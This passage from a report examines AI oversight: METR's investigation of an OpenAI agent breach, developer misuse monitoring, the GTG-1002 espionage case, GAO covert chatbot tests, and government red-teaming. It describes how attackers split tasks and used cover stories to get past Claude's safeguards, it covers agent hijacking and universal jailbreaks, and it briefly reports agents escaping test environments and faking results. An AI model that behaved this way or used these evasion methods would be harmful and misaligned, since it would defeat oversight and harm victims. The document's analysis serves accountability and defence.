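METR's work on the Hugging Face breach illustrates the value and limits of such access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and their findings on the scorer differ from the company's account, which suggests they weren't simply repeating it. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on its own network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report,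 although METR stated that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed.

Casar objected that a few days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the evidence. He also pointed out that the investigators couldn't rule out errors in analysis they had done with AI. METR had acknowledged this, explaining that there were so many records that it had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

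Independence is harder to secure than access. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of the company's models for free. It also acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism even if no one pays it.

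Anthropic gave METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents. The investigation runs for eight weeks and can be extended by agreement. It covers records from outside the period of the breaches, and employees may share confidential information. But it is still an investigation of past failures, and an embedded evaluator would be more useful if it could see an alert like the one on June 27 while the test was running.

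METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models and study their training data, which would help them tell a fault in a model from a fault in a test.

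Companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 promised to hire external auditors. Because the accord covers training as well as deployment, these auditors could in principle check whether staff follow rules such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit. Each company picks its own auditor and has until December 31 to hire one, so a company that had hired nobody by early December would still be on schedule.

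A bipartisan House bill from July would reduce that last problem by requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, with auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes both this bill and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt a model. That power would help with an internal model only if the authorities knew the model existed and heard about the trouble in time. In July, Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

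## How deployed systems are monitored and what monitoring misses

After release, private companies hold most of the evidence about how people use a model, and each has only part of it. Suppose a criminal uses an online bookkeeping assistant to write fake invoices. The developer of the underlying model may have the requests and the replies. The company that sells the assistant knows who the customer is and what the product is for. A victim who pays one of the invoices knows about the loss but has probably never heard of either company.

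### Who can see what

| Party | What it usually sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, outputs and accounts on its own service | What people do with the outputs |
| Cloud host | Customers, payments and volume of traffic | What the conversations are about |
| Deployer | The task and its outcome | The inside of the model, and other companies' problems |
| User or victim | One person's experience | Whether it happened to anyone else |
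| Government | What companies, victims and the press report | Conversations and account records |

A cloud host is a company that runs a developer's model on its own servers for its own customers. The host's contracts determine how much it can read. The developer may know less about those customers than about people who sign up with it directly.

Developers often don't know how people use a product built on their model unless the deployer monitors that use and passes the information on, according to research reviewed by Rao and colleagues. The deployer may not be free to do this, because its logs can contain personal data that it can't legally share without consent, and it may have promised its own business customers privacy. Deployers also can't see all the AI use among their own staff, because some employees use personal AI accounts for work.

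The government normally sees none of this directly. Investigators can seek records about a particular crime, but NIST has not published any agreement term that gives CAISI access to customers' conversations, even when CAISI tests a released model. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude that nobody has complete visibility. A developer's own teams have the deepest technical access, while users and outside researchers often notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

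### How developers look for misuse

Nobody could read every conversation on a large service, so developers narrow them down in stages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of its investigations began with a request about the chikungunya virus and went through all the usual stages.

Monitoring starts with automated classifiers, which are programs, often small AI models, that estimate how likely a prompt or an answer is to involve a prohibited use. A classifier can block the exchange, or let it continue and flag it for later review. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system.

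A single flag reveals little, so the developer combines flags by account and over time. It also looks for signs that several accounts belong to the same people, such as shared network addresses or payment details. In a separate investigation of Chinese security agencies, Anthropic found the same commercial VPN connection in two of three cases.

People then review the most suspicious activity. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the chikungunya application, but staff still investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians and planned the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

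The developer can then restrict or ban accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised where the traffic came from. The operator returned within days. The platform's developers also changed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developers had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

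Finally, a developer can refer a case to the authorities or warn other companies. Anthropic did both, but it didn't name the authorities or say what they did with the information. Some laws require developers to report serious incidents, but referrals like this one seem to be largely voluntary.

### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous conversations are rare, so even a very accurate classifier will be wrong most of the time when it raises a flag. In an invented example, a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

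true flags = 0.90 × 100 = 90

false flags = 0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000

Fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, so the developer adds a second stage, perhaps a larger and slower model that reads the whole conversation. Suppose this stage forwards 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the incorrect ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
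| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | About 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Passed on by the second stage | 81 | About 1,000 | 7.5% |

Reviewers now have about 1,080 conversations to read a day. If each takes ten minutes, the work needs about 23 people on eight-hour shifts, compared with about 2,100 people without the second stage. But the system misses 19 dangerous conversations a day instead of ten.

The 1% figure is probably optimistic. Many of the first classifier's false alarms would come from security professionals and virologists, whose work looks dangerous even on a closer reading, and a second stage adds little if it repeats the first stage's mistakes.

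Combining flags by account can help much more. Suppose the 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and the developer investigates only accounts with at least three flags in a day. If false flags were independent, only about six innocent accounts would reach three. If ten criminals had ten dangerous conversations each, all ten would almost certainly reach it. Investigators would review about 16 accounts, most of them belonging to criminals. But if the 100 dangerous conversations came from 100 separate accounts, the rule would catch almost none of them. A virologist whose ordinary work sets off the classifier every day would also easily reach three flags.

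In practice, a developer wouldn't know that there were 100 dangerous conversations. It can check flagged conversations, but the ten that the classifier missed are among nearly 100 million others. If staff read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, they would have about a 99.9% chance of finding none of the ten. A claim that a classifier catches 90% of misuse must therefore be based mostly on staged attempts, and real attackers may behave differently.

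### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of misuse found by a developer is one Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

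The attackers hid the spying from Claude. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences, and their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scanned networks, wrote code to exploit flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

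A classifier that judged each request separately would have had difficulty detecting this attack. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, which suggests that the pattern over time was more revealing than any single message. The company noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and working with authorities. It published its report on November 13.

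The account omits the campaign's start date, so readers can't tell how long the attackers operated before Anthropic noticed. Some break-ins succeeded despite the monitoring, but it probably cut the campaign short.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish the evidence for its attribution to China. It also didn't list technical traces, such as network addresses or malicious files, that other organisations could have looked for in their own systems. The 80–90% estimate comes from Anthropic's analysis of its own records. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an error in its summary that outside readers had no data to detect. The summary had described thousands of requests per second, but the attackers had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

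Anthropic had reasons to withhold details, such as protecting victims and its own detection methods. It also had a commercial interest in the story, since it used the report to argue that companies should adopt AI for defence. But Anthropic also admitted that the attackers tricked Claude, and that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. These embarrassing admissions make its account more credible.

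The company's 2026 report gives outsiders more usable detail. For example, it lists website and network addresses for a fraudulent dating business. It also describes a Russian espionage case in which the attackers redirected hotel guests' internet traffic to servers they controlled. Microsoft had already described that technique in July 2026, so readers have a second source for part of the case.

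### What practitioners told CAISI

Companies monitor more than misuse. NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, divides monitoring into six categories. The examples in the table are invented and involve a bank's customer assistant.

| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong answers about fees after a model update |
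| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Clerks who approve its suggestions without reading them |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Attempts to get another customer's account details |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and policies? | Missing legal warnings about loans |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Customers in one region losing access to credit |

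The document records practitioners' views. It is not a standard and sets no requirements for companies. In the accompanying announcement, *New Report*, NIST describes the document's main contribution as organising the challenges and reporting "views expressed by experts in the field".

CAISI collected those views at three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two had 33 specialists from federal agencies and 26 from outside government, and the third had 157 participants. Staff took notes instead of recording the sessions, then sorted the participants' comments by theme, along with extracts from 87 papers. The document usually doesn't specify how many people raised a problem, so a complaint from one participant can appear beside a widely shared one. The literature review stopped in June 2025, before the GTG-1002 campaign became public.

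Monitoring misses things partly because logs are fragmented. One AI product may run on many servers and use tools from several companies. If a customer assistant sends a payment to the wrong person, the prompt might be in one company's log, the payment instruction in another's and the bank's approval in a third. An investigator would have to combine these records to find out what went wrong, which is even harder when groups of agents exchange messages.

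Companies also share incidents poorly. Participants weren't sure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws, and saw few incentives to report either. Existing incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. A company that discovers a new kind of attack may therefore keep it to itself while the same attack works on other companies' systems.

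Participants had no trusted guidelines for choosing monitoring methods, and some didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Without agreed methods, two companies could report the same error rate after measuring different things. Checking a deployed system is also hard when nobody knows the right answer. A bank can quickly tell whether its assistant gave the correct balance, but it may take years to learn whether the assistant's advice about a loan was good.

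Other participants complained about money and staff. Monitoring an agent through a long task costs more than checking a short answer, and customers may not pay for it. Participants also thought that many organisations don't check whether users break their terms of service, even though users can adapt some models to produce child sexual abuse material. A well-designed monitoring pipeline at one large developer is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the industry monitors well.

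### Use that the developer can't see

A developer's monitoring depends on people using its service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on a private computer. The developer then receives no prompts, has no account to close and can't recall the copies.

A case in Mali shows how this limits even a successful investigation. Anthropic found that a user, probably a consultant, had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. It ran on local models on the agency's premises, so banning the user stopped the design work but not the platform.

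Some customers of hosted models are almost as hard to monitor. Under zero data retention, which businesses often want for confidential work, the provider doesn't store their conversations. A classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't read earlier conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service with zero data retention to hide its content. Its developers also used accounts without that protection, which probably helped Anthropic understand what they were doing. After the bans, scientists on the platform kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

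Other users spread their work over many conversations. An Iranian group used free accounts across 16 single-person organisations to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the group divided the work into smaller tasks and spread them over later sessions.

Combining records by account doesn't always help, because an account may not represent one person. One account that Anthropic investigated belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential its software used to reach an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their activity would have appeared to a monitor under the legitimate customer's name.

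Misuse that involves several providers is even harder to reconstruct. The fraudulent dating business ran more than 20 apps, and in two weeks of April 2026 its AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude played the characters, another company's model suggested replies for paid workers, and an image model made profile pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed that the business was deceiving customers and charging them for it. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, but each had at first seen only part of the operation.

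### Harm that appears later or somewhere else

Developers can read a request without knowing what the user will do with the answer. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher used Claude to redesign toxins for a national research programme. The same work might lead to a medicine or a poison, and the classifier let most of it through, as Anthropic had intended. The company noticed that the researcher had asked Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. That is suspicious, but scientists also hide unpublished work from competitors. Anthropic didn't accuse the researcher of intending harm. If harm follows, it could happen years later in a laboratory that Anthropic can't observe.

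Ordinary product failures can also escape a system designed to find malicious users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that people complained online that the new version supported conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Those users weren't asking for anything forbidden, so a misuse classifier probably wouldn't have flagged them.

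The complaints worked because the problem affected many people and made for entertaining posts. A fault that affected only kidney patients might never attract the same attention. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a permanent reporting system for each AI product, similar to the US system for reporting vaccine side effects. Anyone affected could submit a report, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to agreed action. A hospital could use such a system to discover, for instance, that its note-taking software often makes mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule.

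Reports from users also have weaknesses. Participants in CAISI's workshops warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Someone who doesn't know that an AI system rejected their job application can't report it. Still, a reporting system could detect problems that don't appear in the developer's logs, without requiring the developer to read everyone's conversations.

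### Counts without a denominator

Suppose one developer reports 40 cases of serious misuse in a year and another reports ten. If the first has 100 million users and the second has 10 million, the second has the higher rate of reported cases, at one per million users compared with 0.4. The first could still have the higher rate of actual misuse if the second employed five times as many investigators and therefore found a larger share of its cases.

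*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this problem arises with self-driving cars. American companies must report certain crashes to a federal agency, but a company whose cars drive more miles will have more crashes even if its cars are equally safe. Several reports may also describe the same crash. The reports are good for spotting problems, but they don't show which company's cars are safer.

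One study covered 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver and compared their crashes with estimates for human drivers. That comparison is fair only if it accounts for mileage and the roads and driving conditions were similar. Lin and colleagues note that serious crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles.

Even choosing a denominator for the rate of AI misuse is difficult. Developers can easily count users and conversations, but the number of people who tried to cause harm would be more informative, and nobody knows it. Anthropic reports that it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. This finding is useful as a warning, but without the total amount of activity and an estimate of what the search missed,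 it can't show whether such use is common or increasing.

A count of zero misuse cases needs the same caution. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models and notes that they have strong safeguards. But the general public has no access to the Mythos models, so there were fewer opportunities to misuse them. Attackers may also have avoided detection. To judge the safeguards, outsiders would need to know how many people had access, how many attempts the filters blocked, and how often the company's monitors detect misuse that its own staff stage as a test.

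### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and many would object to a stranger reading those conversations. In the invented example above, reviewers read about 1,080 conversations a day, and about 1,000 of them are harmless. Without the second stage, they would read 100,000 a day. A lower rate of false alarms protects privacy as well as saving money. False alarms can do more harm when a developer refers cases to the authorities, because police could then visit an innocent person's home.

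Monitoring can also expose the data of people who never chose the service. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, of secretly sending its customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as those of its own model. Anthropic reports almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, some containing sensitive information. If this is true, Anthropic examined the data of people who believed they were using Moonshot's product. Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing a competitor, and outsiders can't check the records, but the privacy problem would arise whenever a reseller hides which model it uses.

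One way to reduce the intrusion is to study groups of conversations instead of individuals. Anthropic's Clio system uses a standard statistical method to sort conversations into clusters of similar ones, and Claude then writes a label for each cluster. Analysts might learn that many people had started asking about a particular medicine without learning who they were. This is a good way to discover unexpected uses, but rare events are hard to see. Analysts would miss ten people planning an attack within a larger cluster unless they looked at much smaller groups, which would make individuals easier to identify. Rao and colleagues also point out that Clio can't establish what a user intended.

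Developers can also give each AI agent an identifier that doesn't name its user, so that investigators can connect its actions across services. The time and details of those actions may still be enough to work out who was using the agent. Classifiers that check messages as they arrive and store nothing are more private. They can block an obvious request for a weapon, but they can't recognise a campaign like GTG-1002, which became visible only over time.

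Anthropic argues that providers should keep some data and verify users' identities before offering their most capable biology models. This is reasonable for a small number of very dangerous capabilities, because one missed case could be catastrophic and a later ban wouldn't undo the harm. It is a much weaker reason to store everybody's conversations, since most people never ask for help with anything so dangerous. A developer could keep flagged conversations for a fixed period, limit which staff can open them, and let an outside auditor check the access records. A business that needs zero retention could still have it for ordinary work, but not for the models that pose the greatest biological risk.

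## Government tests of systems already on the market

Developers can count only the misuse they notice, but government investigators who pose as customers know what they tried to get from the product and whether they succeeded. Government specialists can also test a released product with the developer's help, which lets them find weaknesses an ordinary user might never reach.

### The GAO's covert tests

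In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to get the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan a terrorist attack. They did not tell the companies about the test. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked the GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

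GAO chose four AI platforms using survey and web traffic data. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the tests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions. But the investigators got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing.

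GAO investigators then checked the information through research, site visits and conversations with experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. But the plans contained some mistakes, such as inaccurate maps, and the investigators didn't test every instruction, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO dated its report October 16 and released it on November 18. It withheld the prompts and didn't reveal which platform had produced each result.

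GAO tested each platform only once. By the exact method described earlier for small samples, one success in one trial gives a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of 2.5% to 100%, so the result can't show whether a second investigator would usually succeed on the same platform. GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO's tests had too few trials for statistical significance, captured a single point in time, and didn't support comparisons between platforms. But one success is enough to prove that a persistent user could get past a platform's safeguards.

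A "trial" here means a whole attempt to put together a plan, over several hours and many prompts. A developer that counts individual answers can judge the same test very differently. Kevin Walsh, who co-wrote the report, recalled discussing more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. Its staff noted that the model had given harmless answers to a third of them, refused another third, and responded to others by steering the user towards something less harmful. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards".

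IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, and FedScoop reports that OpenAI identified three responses that fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, ChatGPT broke policy in less than 1% of its answers, but the investigators still got what they wanted. The failure rate is useful to an engineer repairing a filter, but whether the investigators succeeded at all is closer to what matters when one person with a bad purpose keeps trying.

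Unlike the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, GAO's tests had no comparison group. Anthropic objected that the tests therefore didn't measure uplift. GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its investigation. OpenAI pointed out that readers couldn't always tell which details had come from ChatGPT. The investigators had assembled the plans themselves, partly from outside sources and their own experience.

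These are good objections to any claim that chatbots made an attack easier to plan, but they apply much less to the finding about safeguards. The products had refused some of the requests, so each company had presumably meant to prevent such answers, but the investigators still got them.

### What the companies noticed

The tests also showed some of the companies' monitoring, which outsiders rarely see. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether this was for safety or by mistake.

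Suspending an account after the user has the information doesn't by itself prevent an attack, though it could still help if the company also alerted the police in time. A company may also have flagged an account for review without suspending it, which an outside investigator wouldn't see. The companies could settle this by checking their records for the test accounts and publishing when, if ever, their systems flagged them.

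The type of account may have affected the results too. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that it moderates accounts differently and that GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. This may be a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but it also means that an attacker in the United States who pays for an account would face weaker controls.

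All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI reran the old requests on GPT-6 Astra and found that it generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of that result. Even if it is correct, it shows only that the old prompts no longer work as well, and an investigator or attacker who met the new refusals would try something else.

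Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story. In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, the company asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason to keep the prompts from the public, but that reason hardly applies to the company that has to fix the problem.

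GAO's audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, so its November report covered products that people had been using in spring. By the time it came out, OpenAI had released its GPT-6 models with better safeguards, a company spokesperson told ABC News, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). The report is therefore a poor guide to current products, but it remains good evidence about the spring versions, which their developers had considered ready for the public.

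### Testing with the developer's help

CAISI and UK AISI usually test with the developer's cooperation, and the fullest public accounts of their work on released products come from the developers. On September 12, 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI welcomed both posts the same day. The US announcement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*, presents the work as a way to protect American companies from AI security risks.

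OpenAI's main example is ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and use websites for a customer. CAISI had access before the July 2025 launch and used it to learn how the system was built. CAISI later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the customer on other websites they had logged in to.

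The flaws seemed useless to an attacker on their own because of the product's other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

The two published accounts disagree about who initially thought the flaws were harmless. OpenAI says it was CAISI, while CyberScoop says it was OpenAI's engineers. If CyberScoop is right, the company might not have fixed the flaws without CAISI's extra work. OpenAI also doesn't say when CAISI found the attack, so the one-day repair doesn't show how long customers had been using a vulnerable product.

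A capability test of the underlying model would probably have missed this attack, which depended on ordinary software flaws as well as the agent's tendency to follow planted instructions. However, CAISI might have found it before launch, when no customer was at risk, if it had had more time with the finished product.

Anthropic reports that CAISI and UK AISI tested its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. They tested several versions before the release of models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then continued with later versions, and found weaknesses before and after deployment. Anthropic patched some of these individually. Another, a universal jailbreak that worked on many different harmful requests, led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards so that similar attacks would also fail.

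Anthropic doesn't specify which of these weaknesses the testers found after release or how long each repair took. When it published the post, the company was still using at least one recent, effective attack to improve the safeguards. So the ChatGPT Agent case is evidence that a company can repair a product very quickly, but not that companies usually do. A flaw in one piece of software may need a small change, whereas a weakness shared by a whole family of filters may need months of work.

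### Privileged testers and ordinary users

UK AISI's work with OpenAI shows how much more a tester can do with the developer's help. From May 2025, UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, continuing through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI supplied prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, and it switched off the system that bans accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities.

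Some of the fixes changed the product's software, while others changed how OpenAI enforced its policies or trained its classifiers. Several problems appeared only when UK AISI tested the whole product. In some configurations, for instance, harmful material could pass in or out without going through moderation, which a test of the filter alone would not have revealed.

OpenAI reported that by the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and that its attempts set off many alarms. OpenAI concluded that an ordinary attacker would probably attract attention and eventually lose their account.

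GAO's investigators had none of UK AISI's privileges and faced the companies' active enforcement systems, but they still got usable information within hours. Only one company suspended an account after the testing. These results are compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, because UK AISI tested protections against biological misuse, on which OpenAI had spent heavily, while GAO tested other subjects on four companies' products. But they are a reason not to assume that strong protection in one field extends to others. A test done with monitoring on and without the company's knowledge is also more convincing than an estimate of how monitoring would affect an attacker.

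Cooperative testing makes it easier to identify which part of a system produced a result. A covert investigator who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model declined, a filter blocked the answer or the account was already under suspicion. UK AISI could switch off parts of the system one at a time to find out which had failed, and Anthropic gave testers the live scores from its classifiers for the same reason. Both companies also found that longer collaboration uncovered more complicated weaknesses than a single evaluation would.

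### Foreign models and federal purchases

CAISI can test a published foreign model without an agreement with its developer. In September 2025 it evaluated three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models. CAISI compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

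BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Attackers' instructions were 12 times as likely to hijack R1-0528 as the US models |
| Malicious requests, with jailbreaks | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the US models with 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated them at four times the US models' rate |
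| Cost | One US model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, for similar performance |

The second row is the easiest to interpret because it gives both rates. A ratio of 12 could describe rates of 1% and 12% or of 8% and 96%, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its e-mail. The comparison also depends on what CAISI tested. A company that sells access to a model can add filters around it, while somebody who downloads a model gets only the refusals its developer trained into it. Including OpenAI's gpt-oss, which can also be downloaded, makes the comparison fairer.

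The evaluation combined security with commercial competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost, security and adoption as the areas in which DeepSeek lagged, but a less popular model can still be secure. CAISI's instructions from the Commerce Department include assessing foreign competitors, which explains the combination but is also a reason to consider each measurement separately. The difference between 94% and 8% is probably too large for the choice of prompts alone to explain.

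Such a finding can't lead to a repair like the one OpenAI made in a day, because even if DeepSeek trained a safer model, people would still have copies of the old one. The evaluation is mainly useful to businesses that are choosing a model, or that already use DeepSeek's and need to add their own filters. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 had the same use.

Federal agencies are large customers for AI systems. In 2026 CAISI partnered with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, on evaluating AI systems that agencies use. In a January 2026 GAO review, officials from the GSA and four departments named "early testing and continuous evaluation" among the challenges of buying AI. If a system tests badly, an agency can refuse to buy it, or write a contract that requires a new test whenever the supplier changes the model, without needing a new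 law.

### Who decides what gets published

GAO is part of the legislative branch, so the White House can't order it to keep a report private. That independence mattered in November 2026 because CAISI had largely stopped publishing its own assessments.

NIST had held back results before. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise in which about 40 researchers tested several AI systems, including Meta's Llama, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report on the exercise, and people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies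 had been very difficult under President Biden too.

The exercise had also tested NIST's guidance on the risks of generative AI, and participants found some of its categories too vague to use. The companies could learn about flaws in their products from the representatives they had sent, but without the report, other users of the guidance had no way to learn about the problem with its categories.

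### What a government can do with a bad result

In the United States, a bad test result mostly leads to a voluntary fix. NIST describes product improvements under CAISI's agreements as voluntary, and GAO made no recommendations because it had reviewed private products instead of a federal programme. Its report may still lead to changes in the law. Hassan is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI safety. She wants stronger safeguards before release, regular updates, and reports to law enforcement about illegal activity.

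Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those already on sale. It can demand documents from a provider. If these don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model and its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

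After that, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider, including for refusing access. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

| | United States | European Union |
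|---|---|---|
| Access to a released model | By agreement, or as an ordinary user | The Commission can require it |
| Usual response to a bad result | Voluntary fix | Voluntary fix or a binding demand |
| Restricting a model | No power under CAISI's agreements; export controls have been used | The Commission can restrict or withdraw it |
| Fines under these arrangements | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

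Legal power would have made little difference to the ChatGPT Agent flaws, because OpenAI agreed that they were dangerous and fixed them faster than any regulator could have written an order. Legal power matters more when a company disputes the finding or would lose money by acting on it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both questioned what the results of GAO's tests meant. The Commission would need firmer evidence than one trial per platform to defend a restriction in court, so it would probably have to run its own evaluation first.

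The European Commission can stop a provider from offering a model in Europe, but it can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Its power to demand access is also useful only if it has enough skilled staff to examine what it gets.

### Measuring what monitoring misses

A developer has to rely mostly on staged attempts to estimate how much misuse its classifiers miss. But its own staff know how the classifiers work and may unconsciously stage the kinds of attack they expect. Covert government tests provide attempts that the developer didn't design and can't specially prepare for. Afterwards, the developer can look up the test accounts in its records to see which attempts its systems flagged, how quickly, and whether a person ever looked at them.

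Pre-release tests can't provide this information. Many run without the account controls that customers face, and the developer knows they are happening. Even a test with every filter switched on can't show whether a tired reviewer would open the right case six months later.

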